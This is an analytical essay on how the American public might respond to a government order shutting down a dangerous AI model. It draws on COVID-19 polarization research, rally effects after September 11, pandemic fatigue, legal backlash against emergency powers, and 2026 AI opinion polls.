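Goldstein and Wiedemann instead argue that Republicans already distrusted scientific experts and large government programs, and that pandemic rules involved both. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites a study which found that conservatives' trust in science declined between 1974 and 2010, while liberals' and moderates' trust stayed fairly stable. Before the pandemic, Republicans had also been less likely to evacuate when the government warned of hurricanes.

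To test the idea, Goldstein and Wiedemann used 2017 flu vaccination rates among older and poorer Americans as a stand-in for trust in science. After a stay-at-home order, movement fell about 10% more in counties where vaccination was 10 percentage points higher. The measure is rough because vaccination also depends on having a doctor nearby, but the pandemic could not have affected the 2017 rates.

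The researchers doubt that Republicans were simply copying Trump. He became more openly opposed to restrictions only after most of the study period had passed, and many Republican governors were taking the virus seriously at the time. In a May 2020 poll, Republicans trusted the president's decisions only slightly more than their governor's. The researchers concede that they can't rule out imitation.

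In *Who is (not) complying with the U.S. social distancing directive and why?*, Fazio, Ruisch and colleagues (2021) at Ohio State University measured trust directly. They recruited 2,001 online participants in early May 2020 and, to avoid relying on self-reports alone, also tested their distancing in ten simulated scenes. In one, participants clicked on the spot where they would put their towel on a crowded beach. In another, they moved a slider to show how far they would keep from a stranger in a crosswalk. In related studies, people who kept more distance in the simulations were less likely to report catching COVID-19 over the next four months, even after the researchers accounted for their self-reported behavior.

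*Politicized pandemic shaped compliance with social distancing* (Caldwell, 2021) reports that people who trusted scientists kept more distance and people with faith in Trump kept less. Fazio thinks far more people would have complied if the public had heard "a single coherent voice". That may be right, but the study compared different people at one moment. Its survey couldn't distinguish any participants who had distrusted scientists for decades from any who started when Trump contradicted the scientists.

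Prior views can't be the whole explanation, because they should have divided the parties as much in the first month as they did later, and the Vanderbilt surveys found Democrats and Republicans about equally worried at first. A general dislike of government power doesn't fit well either, since in *Morbid Polarization* Republicans favored national control measures, while Democrats favored welfare policies. More likely, older attitudes made some messages easier to accept than others. In 2020, a Republican politician had a receptive audience for attacks on health officials but would not have had one for attacks on the police.

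This matters for AI because the older attitudes might conflict. A shutdown order is a heavy intervention in business, which many Republicans would normally oppose, but it could also be seen as a national security measure against a dangerous system, which many of them would normally support. Politicians would have some freedom to choose how to present it.

### The same plan from politicians and from experts

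If the messenger matters so much, a government might do better with a less partisan one. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested this in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person read either a plan that put public health first, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown, or one that put the economy first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The plans drew on real proposals and included contact tracing and travel restrictions, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. The researchers randomly attributed each plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. Since the content of each plan stayed the same, any difference in support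 for it came from who was said to have proposed it.

In all seven countries, people preferred a plan from their own side's politicians to the same plan from the other side's. Plans from experts and bipartisan coalitions had broader support. The coefficient for this advantage was 0.20 across all the countries, in the study's own units, and 0.37 in Sweden, where politicians were also more polarizing. The United States was not exceptional, which is useful here because so much of the other evidence is American.

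People also supported a plan more when they felt warmly toward whoever had proposed it. The link was slightly stronger in the United States than on average, but feelings explained only about 4% of the variation in support left after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. The researchers didn't manipulate those feelings, so the feelings may not have caused the support.

Researchers followed up with 2,463 of the American respondents in October and November 2020, asking about sharing vaccines with other countries. Politicians again polarized opinion, and experts and bipartisan coalitions polarized it less.

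These results are encouraging, but people were responding to a hypothetical plan, and the experts in it were anonymous and explicitly nonpartisan. In a real emergency, the public would know the experts' names and employers, and some people may turn against them after a few weeks of television appearances. Flores and colleagues warn that politicizing experts damages their credibility and that conservatives' trust in experts has begun to erode around the world.

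Experts may also disagree along political lines. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* that ideology predicted critical care physicians' beliefs about COVID-19 treatments, as it did the general public's. A preference for partisan cable news contributed to the divide, while exposure to scientific research did not. If physicians can divide this way, AI researchers probably can too.

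None of these studies compares the same expert before and after becoming a partisan figure, so we don't know how much of the advantage would remain, though the mechanism gives a reason for pessimism.

If people support experts because they see them as nonpartisan, an expert who seems to have joined one party's side should lose that advantage with the other party's supporters. This could happen quickly after an AI incident, since many of the people who understand the model best would work for the company that built it or for the administration that wants it shut down.

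### How a neutral issue acquires party sides

Voting by mail shows how fast an issue can become partisan. Before 2020, Democrats and Republicans voted by mail at nearly equal rates where they could. Lockhart, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *America's electorate is increasingly polarized along partisan lines about voting by mail*, surveyed more than 5,000 eligible voters in April 2020 and a similar number in June. In April, Democrats were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to prefer voting by mail, and by June the gap had roughly doubled. The gap was wider among respondents who read scientific projections about the pandemic, so expert information does not always reduce partisan disagreement.

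Compliance usually starts to split by party when prominent leaders publicly take opposite positions, and the process can pause when they stop. *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders?* cites research in which American party leaders briefly converged on the pandemic around April 2020 and voters' behavior converged as well. But open disagreement may not be necessary. In the experiment by Flores and colleagues, associating a plan with one side's politicians was enough to divide people, even though nobody in the experiment argued against it.

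Some issues split by party more easily than others. Dickson and Hobolt argue that people rely more on cues when they are uncertain and have no settled opinion, as most people were about a new virus. An issue also divides people more easily if it resembles an older dispute, as pandemic rules resembled arguments about science and individual freedom. Direct experience of the danger may slow the split, judging by results from places with severe outbreaks, but rarely stops it. Party divisions tend to harden once they form. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* reports a poll from early May 2020 in which 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately.

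A shutdown order would meet several of these conditions on its first day. A president or an appointee would announce it, few people could check the facts or would have felt the harm themselves, and the debate over it would resemble existing arguments about regulation and corporate power. The main open question would be whether the other party's leaders attacked the order, and they would probably have to decide before anyone knew exactly what the model had done.

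## How long does support for emergency measures last?

A politician who attacks an emergency order in its first week risks a public backlash. When the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticized President Carter the day after the 1979 seizure of American hostages in Iran, the public reacted so badly that he reversed himself and urged the country to rally behind Carter. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson 2003) reports that Carter's approval rose, then fell steeply as his efforts to free the hostages kept failing.

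An emergency measure after an AI incident could receive some of the same early goodwill. How long that goodwill would last depends partly on whether one counts approval of a leader, support for a restriction or compliance with it, because these fade at different speeds.

### Why people rally

In 1973, the political scientist John Mueller published the first systematic study of the rally effect, covering presidents from Truman to Johnson. He argued that an event produces a rally if it is international, involves the United States and especially the president directly, and is specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He also found that the public responded to bad news much as it did to good news. His list of rally events includes the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the Soviet launch of Sputnik.

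Sputnik is the closest of these to an AI incident because it was a technological shock from a rival power. If a foreign government used an AI system to attack American hospitals, the attack would meet all of Mueller's conditions. If an American company lost control of its own model, the incident would not be international, and the president might have no obvious part in it until the shutdown order. A rally could still follow, but Mueller's work gives less reason to expect one.

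Researchers disagree about why rallies happen. In one account, people who feel a common threat turn to the president as a symbol of the nation. Richard Brody, another political scientist, proposed instead that opposition leaders stop criticizing the president, so the news contains little that would turn anyone against him. Brody pointed out that Americans rallied in 1975, when Cambodian forces seized the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, but not in 1968, when North Korea seized the navy ship *Pueblo*. The threat to the nation was similar in both cases, so he thought it couldn't explain the difference.

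Hetherington and Nelson reply to Brody that President Ford sent Marines to rescue the *Mayaguez*, while President Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity. They also suspect that Brody reversed cause and effect, and that Connally went quiet because the public had already rallied, as did Democratic leaders after attacking the 1983 invasion of Grenada. They conclude that a shared threat starts a rally and that the opposition's willingness to criticize strongly influences when it ends. Their conclusion rests on a handful of cases, but it fits what happened after September 11.

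### Fourteen months of George W. Bush

President Bush's approval rating in the Gallup poll was 51% on September 10, 2001, and 86% five days later. It peaked at 90%, took almost six months to fall to 80%, and was 68% in November 2002. This was the largest and longest rally in presidential approval that polls had recorded. After the Cuban missile crisis and the 1991 Gulf War, approval had nearly returned to its earlier level within six to eight months.

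The partisan gap in approval of President Bush shrank sharply after the September 11 attacks, but most of it had returned a year later. A month before the attacks, 89% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats approved of Bush, a gap of 61 points. On September 21, 2001, 98% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats did, a gap of 14 points. By early October 2002 the gap was back to 50 points, almost entirely because Democratic approval had fallen. Democratic leaders had mostly kept supporting the war on terrorism but had spent the year criticizing Bush on energy, corporate scandals and the economy.

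Trust in government faded sooner than approval of the president. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what was right at least most of the time rose from 30% in March 2001 to 64% after the September 11 attacks. It had fallen to 49% by December and was near its March 2001 level by July 2002.

An ABC News poll from January 2002 suggests that support can fade because people go back to judging the government on other issues, not necessarily because they think it is handling the emergency badly. In the poll, 69% of people trusted the government when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, but only 38% did when it mentioned the economy, health care and education. After an AI incident, an administration could likewise lose support for a shutdown order because people are unhappy about gasoline prices.

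### Leaders who got no rally in 2020

COVID-19 raised approval of leaders in many countries, even though it was neither an attack nor a diplomatic crisis. During the first 120 days of 2020, approval rose by an average of 14 points for world leaders and by 15 to 20 points for US governors, according to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill's *COVID-19 shapes approval of leaders* (2020). Approval of Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, rose from 46% to 71%, and approval of New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, rose from 44% to 71%.

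President Trump's approval rating rose by about 3 points. Good Authority's *Why Trump has received a much smaller approval bump* (2020) gives three reasons: many people disapproved of how he was handling the pandemic, the parties were unusually hostile to each other, and his ratings had rarely risen above 44%. European governments made some of the same mistakes, including delay and too little testing, so poor performance alone doesn't explain his smaller gain. Polarization alone doesn't explain it either, because governors in the same country were winning support from both parties.

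In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro's popularity fell sharply when covid-19 arrived. Good Authority's *Does the public rally behind leaders who get covid-19* suggests that by insisting the virus wasn't serious, he removed the threat people would have rallied against. The net approval of Japan's prime minister, Shinzō Abe, also fell, from -17 to -23, according to Morning Consult's *Approval Rises for World Leaders Amid Pandemic*, even though Japan had so far done comparatively well against the virus. Axios' *Pandemic saps trust in many world leaders, but not Angela Merkel* (2020) attributed his poor ratings that summer largely to the economy.

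Bolsonaro's case is the most relevant to an AI incident. A president who had spent years calling AI risks exaggerated would find it hard to rally people behind a shutdown order that contradicted that message. Supporters would have to change their minds quickly, and opponents would ask why the president had taken so long to act.

Restrictions can themselves raise support for a government. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used a survey that happened to be running in western Europe when seven countries locked down. It compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown took effect with people who answered just after. Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 points higher among those who answered after. Their trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the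 full scale. School and workplace closures had no such effect.

Bol and colleagues doubt that this was an ordinary rally, because support didn't rise with the number of deaths. They think citizens understood that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments responsible. But nobody could know yet whether the lockdowns were working, and frightened people may have rallied around their government's most dramatic action. The survey also ended on April 3, three weeks after the earliest of the seven lockdowns, so it covers only the early weeks, when support is easiest to keep.

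By late July 2020, most of the leaders in the polling that Axios reported were losing support, with Germany's Angela Merkel the main exception. In Britain, the sense of national and local unity that grew during the first wave had disappeared by September, according to the review *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*.

### Fear is not enough

People can approve of a president without accepting restrictions. The best American evidence on restrictions comes from a survey of 1,488 people between November 2001 and January 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that killed several people. Even then, support depended heavily on the measure. Michigan State University's *Americans unwilling to give up civil liberties in exchange for enhanced security* (2002) reports that 71% of respondents wanted to make membership in a terrorist organization a crime and 54% supported a national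 identity card. But 66% opposed government monitoring of phone calls and email, and 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant.

*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) reports a survey in which people who felt more threatened were less protective of civil liberties, but this depended on whether they trusted the government. People with little trust were unwilling to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt.

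Darren Davis's later book, published by the Russell Sage Foundation, gives estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as ideology and patriotism. People who were very worried about another attack and always trusted the government chose civil liberties over security in an estimated 46 to 50% of their answers, compared with 67 to 72% for people who weren't worried and never trusted it. These estimates can't prove that trust made people more willing to give up civil liberties, but they suggest that frightening people is a poor way to win over those who distrust the administration.

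Davis found in *Negative Liberty* that Americans still felt threatened over the next three years, but their trust in government fell sharply. The most anxious people were the most likely to lose that trust. The partisan gap also widened, with strong Democrats giving the pro-liberties answer 13 points more often than strong Republicans in the first survey and 23 points more often by the autumn of 2004. A government that kept warning the public about a dangerous model might lose support in the same way if it didn't persuade people that it was handling the danger well.

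General willingness to give up civil liberties for security declined quickly in Gallup's polls. In January 2002, 47% of Americans said the government should do whatever was necessary to prevent terrorism, even if it violated basic civil liberties. By September, only 33% did (Carlson, 2002, *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising*). Yet in the same September poll, just 15% thought the Bush administration had gone too far, while 55% thought it had the balance about right and 26% wanted it to go further.

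So people can turn against emergency powers in principle and still go along with the ones already in place. One likely reason is that most Americans seldom noticed the new security measures in their own lives. For the same reason, the public might tolerate a halt to training new AI models for years, but people would notice more if a model they use every day were shut down.

The party that is more supportive can also change. In 2011, 69% of Republicans said it was sometimes necessary to give up rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, according to AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021). By 2021, only 46% of Republicans said so, while the share of Democrats had barely changed, at 64%. An emergency measure may therefore rely on one party's support in its first year and the other's later.

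### How people grew tired of restrictions

During COVID-19, the length of a restriction seems to have affected public support more than its strictness. In a German experiment on hypothetical lockdowns, a longer lockdown period reduced support the most, while the number of restrictions and their flexibility made little difference. A Spanish survey also found that people were less willing to stay confined for longer proposed periods. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes both studies, along with American surveys in which support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then held steady until November.

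Compliance also fell, but only for behaviors that required a sacrifice. Between spring and late autumn of 2020, the share of Americans who said they stayed home except for essential activities or exercise dropped from about 80% to 41%, while the share wearing face coverings rose from 39% to 89%, according to ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue*.

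The same thing happened in much of the world. Across 14 countries, people became less careful about avoiding gatherings for about six months after the first restrictions, even allowing for changes in the rules, and then became slightly more careful again. Mask wearing, however, kept rising. In phone records from 124 countries, time spent at home also declined and then partly recovered. The decline was gentler in countries where people trust one another, but trust in government made no clear difference. Bollyky and colleagues' figures could not show how trust relates to this decline, because they measure peak reductions in movement.

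Compliance may fall because people learn more about their own risk, but weariness also seems to play a part. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports an experiment with 1,584 people that manipulated how demotivated they felt. Participants who felt more demotivated said they were less likely to follow health advice. The experiment measured intentions rather than behavior, but the result makes it harder to dismiss fatigue as an excuse.

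Fatigue can also turn into anger at the government. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. People found it harder to keep following restrictions as time passed and as the rules became stricter. Those who grew tired became more likely to support protests and believe conspiracy theories. The researchers interviewed some of the same people more than once and saw discontent follow fatigue, which is stronger evidence than a single survey would provide.

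*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that people in four Western democracies became less satisfied with their political systems as the burden on them grew, but their support for democracy itself and their solidarity with each other did not erode.

Jørgensen and colleagues also found that fatigue fell when COVID-19 deaths rose, apparently because the visible danger reminded people why they were making the effort. After a successful shutdown order, people would see no such danger, and critics could say it had never been real.

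### The legal backlash

In the United States, opposition to pandemic rules lasted longer than the rules did. Kaiser Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, found that by September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers. These laws ranged from limits on mask orders to limits on governors' emergency powers, so fewer than 26 states had limited their governors' powers.

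Pennsylvania and Ohio both limited their governors' emergency powers in 2021. In May, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. That dispute may have been partisan, since the state had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. Ohio's legislature had acted in March, even though most of its members were Republicans, like Governor Mike DeWine. It overrode his veto to end states of emergency after 90 days without its approval and to let itself cancel health orders.

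Ohio is the more worrying example for anyone planning an AI shutdown. Compliance there was fairly similar across party lines in the spring of 2020, but a year later legislators limited Governor DeWine's emergency powers. State laws like this would not limit a federal order to an AI company, but Congress could pass a similar one.

Some scholars think officials caused part of the backlash themselves. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that experts, journalists and officials dismissed reasonable dissent during the pandemic and treated disagreement over policy as a moral failing. One of their main examples is the hostile reception of the Great Barrington Declaration, an October 2020 statement by three scientists who wanted to protect vulnerable people and let everyone else resume normal life. Macedo and Lee point out that planners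 writing before 2020 had doubted whether prolonged closures would work and had warned about their costs. They also argue that states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived.

That last claim is the easiest to dispute. Many people stayed home without an order, so states with strict and loose rules could have similar death rates even if staying home saved many lives. States that were hit hard also had more reason to adopt strict rules. As for dissent, the declaration got a great deal of publicity, and the people who wrote it met the US health secretary soon after signing it, so they were hardly shut out. Defenders of the officials add that a government can't reopen every argument while hospitals are filling up.

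Macedo and Lee's narrower point, that restrictions lasting months need open debate about their costs, is more convincing. It seems to conflict with Brody's account of rallies, in which support lasts longer when critics keep quiet, but both could be right over different periods. Critics' silence may help a government through the first weeks, but people who later conclude that officials hid or mocked serious objections may trust them less in the next emergency. No study has tested whether more open debate in 2020 would have kept support higher in 2021.

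### A rough time course

The two crises suggest the following sequence. The last column is a guess, and it assumes an incident that the public finds alarming.

| Time since the crisis began | After September 11 | During COVID-19 | After an AI shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three weeks | Bush's approval reaches 90%, including 84% of Democrats | Most leaders gain support; lockdowns add to it | Most people acquiesce, and many critics wait |
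| One to three months | Trust in government falls from 64% to 49% | US support for distancing drops and the parties separate | Users complain, and the partisan gap opens |
| Four to ten months | Trust returns almost to its old level | Most leaders' ratings fall; distancing declines | Support depends on whether the government has shown convincing evidence |
| A year or more | The partisan gap in approval is back to 50 points | Many states limit emergency powers | Legislators may restrict the power itself |

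Public support would probably move through this sequence faster after an AI incident. September 11 killed almost 3,000 people in one morning, and COVID-19 kept killing people for years. An AI incident that killed a dozen people, or none, would produce a smaller rally. Even a very large crisis may raise a president's approval only slightly, as in 2020, when President Trump gained 3 points.

An order lasting a few days would fall almost entirely within the period of goodwill. Most users would treat it as an outage, few would have time to organize against it, and the opposition would risk looking irresponsible if it criticized it too soon. The government could act on incomplete evidence and still expect most people to accept the order.

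After two or three months, the same order would need support that didn't depend on the fear that first justified it, because that fear would have faded. Businesses would have added up their losses, and people would be judging the administration on other things again. The public might tire slowly of an order against one model, though, because users could switch to a rival and stop thinking about it. If the government shut down whole data centers, users would have fewer alternatives, and support might not last a month.

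## How divided is the public over AI in 2026?

Existing opinions about AI would affect how the public responds to a shutdown order. In American polls from 2026, Democrats and Republicans answer almost alike when asked about rules for AI in general, but they are about 60 points apart when asked about a fight between one AI company and one member of President Trump's cabinet.

### Near-agreement on general rules

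Majorities of both parties support other safeguards besides the guaranteed off switch, which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted in June. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". In a May poll described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that similar shares of each party, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

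These polls had different sponsors and methods. The AI Policy Institute ran its own survey using opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys online, and gave the report a title that reflects a position, *The AI Safety Majority*. According to *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight, which sells polling, sponsored its own survey of 1,690 adults. It recruited them partly at random. Fox News had a Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly survey 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a voter file. Since the results are so similar, one sponsor's choices probably didn't create the agreement.

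The size of the majorities is less reliable. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) presents the off-switch question as a bare statement to agree or disagree with. Survey respondents tend to agree with such statements whatever the subject, especially if they haven't thought much about it, and few people would object to a "guaranteed" safety device that seems to have no drawbacks. Most of the institute's other policy questions included an objection or offered a rival policy. In the eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The policies also differed, so the lower figures don't measure the effect of the wording exactly.

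The question in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) also had only four possible answers, from strong support to strong opposition, so nobody could say they were unsure. The same people could say so when asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and 35% did, while only 49% chose the government. The phrase "found to pose a risk" also treats the risk as established, which people would be arguing about after a real incident.

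Even some general questions produce larger partisan gaps. The AI Policy Institute reports that the widest gap in its study was 11 points, on export controls, but its full results include a 17-point gap on its question closest to a halt in training. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. Much of this apparent support for a halt is opposition to having no regulation, because only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans still chose the ban when the alternative was safety requirements.

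AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports responses from 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With groups that small, and allowing for the survey's weighting, a partisan gap has to reach roughly 7 to 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 17-point gap on the ban is well above that range.

The survey with the best sample also found a substantial gap between the parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from a panel whose members were selected at random instead of volunteering. Between mid-June and mid-July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question named nobody, but a Republican administration was in office, and Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say the government had done about the right amount (31% against 12%). Fewer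 than one in ten people in either party said it had done too much.

The wording of a question can change the partisan gap, even on the same subject. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while about six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

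### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The clearest poll questions that name specific actors are about a dispute in early 2026. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

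Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters in March. The polling firm described Anthropic's position and Hegseth's, then asked voters which was closer to their own. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

Another poll shows the gap opening among a single group of people. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on February 25 and published the results in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The questions ranged from general principles to measures a government might use against a company:

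| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
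| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57% | 29% | 28 |

On the last question, 45% of adults opposed using emergency laws, 35% supported it and 20% were unsure. Among Republicans, 54% supported it. Republicans usually dislike government interference in business, so this suggests they cared more about who was interfering, or about the military purpose, than about the general principle.

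Hegseth wanted Anthropic to permit more uses of its technology, so neither poll measured support for shutting down a dangerous model. A Democrat who opposed forcing a company to help with weapons could consistently support forcing it to switch off a system that had killed people. In the Morning Consult poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were probably reacting to the question's description of it.

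These comparisons also can't prove that the names caused the split, because the questions differed in other ways. In June, Verasight ran an experiment that changed only the name. It asked respondents about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half read that Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Republican support was 59% without Sanders' name and 48% with it.

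Each half of the sample had about 840 people, so the true effect on Republicans could be several points larger or smaller than 11. Even so, nearly half of Republicans supported a radical proposal that they knew came from Sanders, so a politician's name can reduce agreement between the parties without eliminating it.

People's answers may depend more on the politician named in the question than on the company. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, without naming any official. Both Democrats and Republicans leaned toward the government, although 56% of all respondents said they didn't know enough to choose. In March, when Hegseth spoke for the government, almost no Democrats sided with it. The two questions covered different subjects, safety and military use, but Democratic support for Anthropic in the spring was probably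 partly opposition to Hegseth.

### President Trump and the companies

Democrats and Republicans also differ over President Trump's handling of AI, but by much less than over his overall job performance. *Trump and AI* (2026), one page of results from a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, puts approval of his AI policy at 4% among Democrats, 15% among independents and 40% among Republicans. His overall job approval was 4% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans. The page names no pollster or sponsor, but the AI Policy Institute probably ran the survey, because the layout and sample description closely match those of the institute's June results.

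In the same survey, 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, while almost none were unsure about his presidency. Most Republicans (73%) wanted safety to be the priority in AI, yet only 28% thought it was Trump's priority. Many of these voters could follow Trump whether he supported or opposed a shutdown. They could support one he ordered as the caution they already wanted. If a later president ordered one and Trump attacked it, they would have few settled opinions to stop them from agreeing with him.

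Other polls also show that his record on AI is unpopular. In September, 57% of Americans said he had handled the issue poorly and 23% said well, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

The reputations of some AI companies have also become more partisan. In an annual Harris Poll ranking reported in Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was just 1 point, even though the company had fought the administration that year.

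The same shutdown order might therefore divide people differently depending on which company received it. But a company's reputation is a weak guide to how they would divide. In March, voters split sharply over Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth, yet the company's overall reputation was still almost the same in both parties. People can take sides in a political fight without changing their general opinion of the company.

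### A worry that decides few votes

Many Americans expect AI to do terrible harm but don't treat it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title somewhat overstates the finding, since voters can care about extinction and still rank the cost of rent higher. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October.

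Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, 20% said Republicans were the better party on the issue and 19% said Democrats were (The Washington Times, 2026). Another 33% thought neither party was handling it adequately, and 24% saw little difference between them.

Since then, each party has held a small lead in a poll. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage in early October, though many people trusted neither party or were unsure.

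The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have handled various issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same. Overall, respondents gave that answer more often for AI regulation than for any other policy in the survey.

This is useful to a government that needs support from both parties, because voters don't yet see AI as belonging to one side.

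### Younger and older adults

Age divides Americans more than party does on some questions about AI, but not always in the same direction.

| View | Source | Youngest group | 65 and older |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | AI Policy Institute | 41% (18–34) | 73% |
| Federal action on AI regulation is urgent | Balara | 69% (under 30) | 84% |
| Very concerned about AI that humans can't control or shut down | Verasight | 34% (18–29) | 56% |
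| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues | 57% (18–25) | 44% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the United States | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 47% (18–29) | 30% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the environment | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 67% (18–29) | 35% |

Older people are more worried in the first three rows, and younger people are more negative in the last three. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, but older and younger people also seem to worry about different things. Verasight found that older adults were far more likely than younger adults to be very concerned about biological weapons and loss of control, while the age groups were similarly concerned about job losses. Younger adults in the Annenberg survey were especially pessimistic about the environment and employment.

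Young people's dislike of AI therefore might not lead them to support a shutdown order. The government would probably justify the order by pointing to loss of control or an attack, which worry older people more. Younger adults would also lose more from a shutdown. In Verasight's survey, 33% of people under 30 used AI tools at least once a day, compared with 20% of people 65 and older. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters under 35 wanted a guaranteed off switch, 12 points below the figure for all voters.

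### Other countries

The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between two made-up proposals whose features varied at random (a conjoint experiment), so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

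Each proposal aimed for either public safety or technological innovation, took its rules from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, respondents might choose between a national safety plan written by a government and an international innovation plan written by companies. They made nine such choices, about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks.

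Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. That understates the preference, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of the pairs. In those pairs, one proposal had to win and the other had to lose, so the average for each goal was automatically 50%. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the goals differed, then:

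*0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%*

This gives a *p* of about 60%. When people had to choose between safety and innovation, a clear majority chose safety, but roughly four in ten chose innovation. That majority is much smaller than the 80% or more in American questions about an off switch.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules made by governments to rules made by companies. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

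Left-right ideology made no clear difference to these choices, which is encouraging. However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology through views on economic matters such as income equality and public ownership, not through party loyalty. They also did not attribute their proposals to any political side. Naming one might divide people over AI, as it did over pandemic plans in the experiment by Flores and colleagues.

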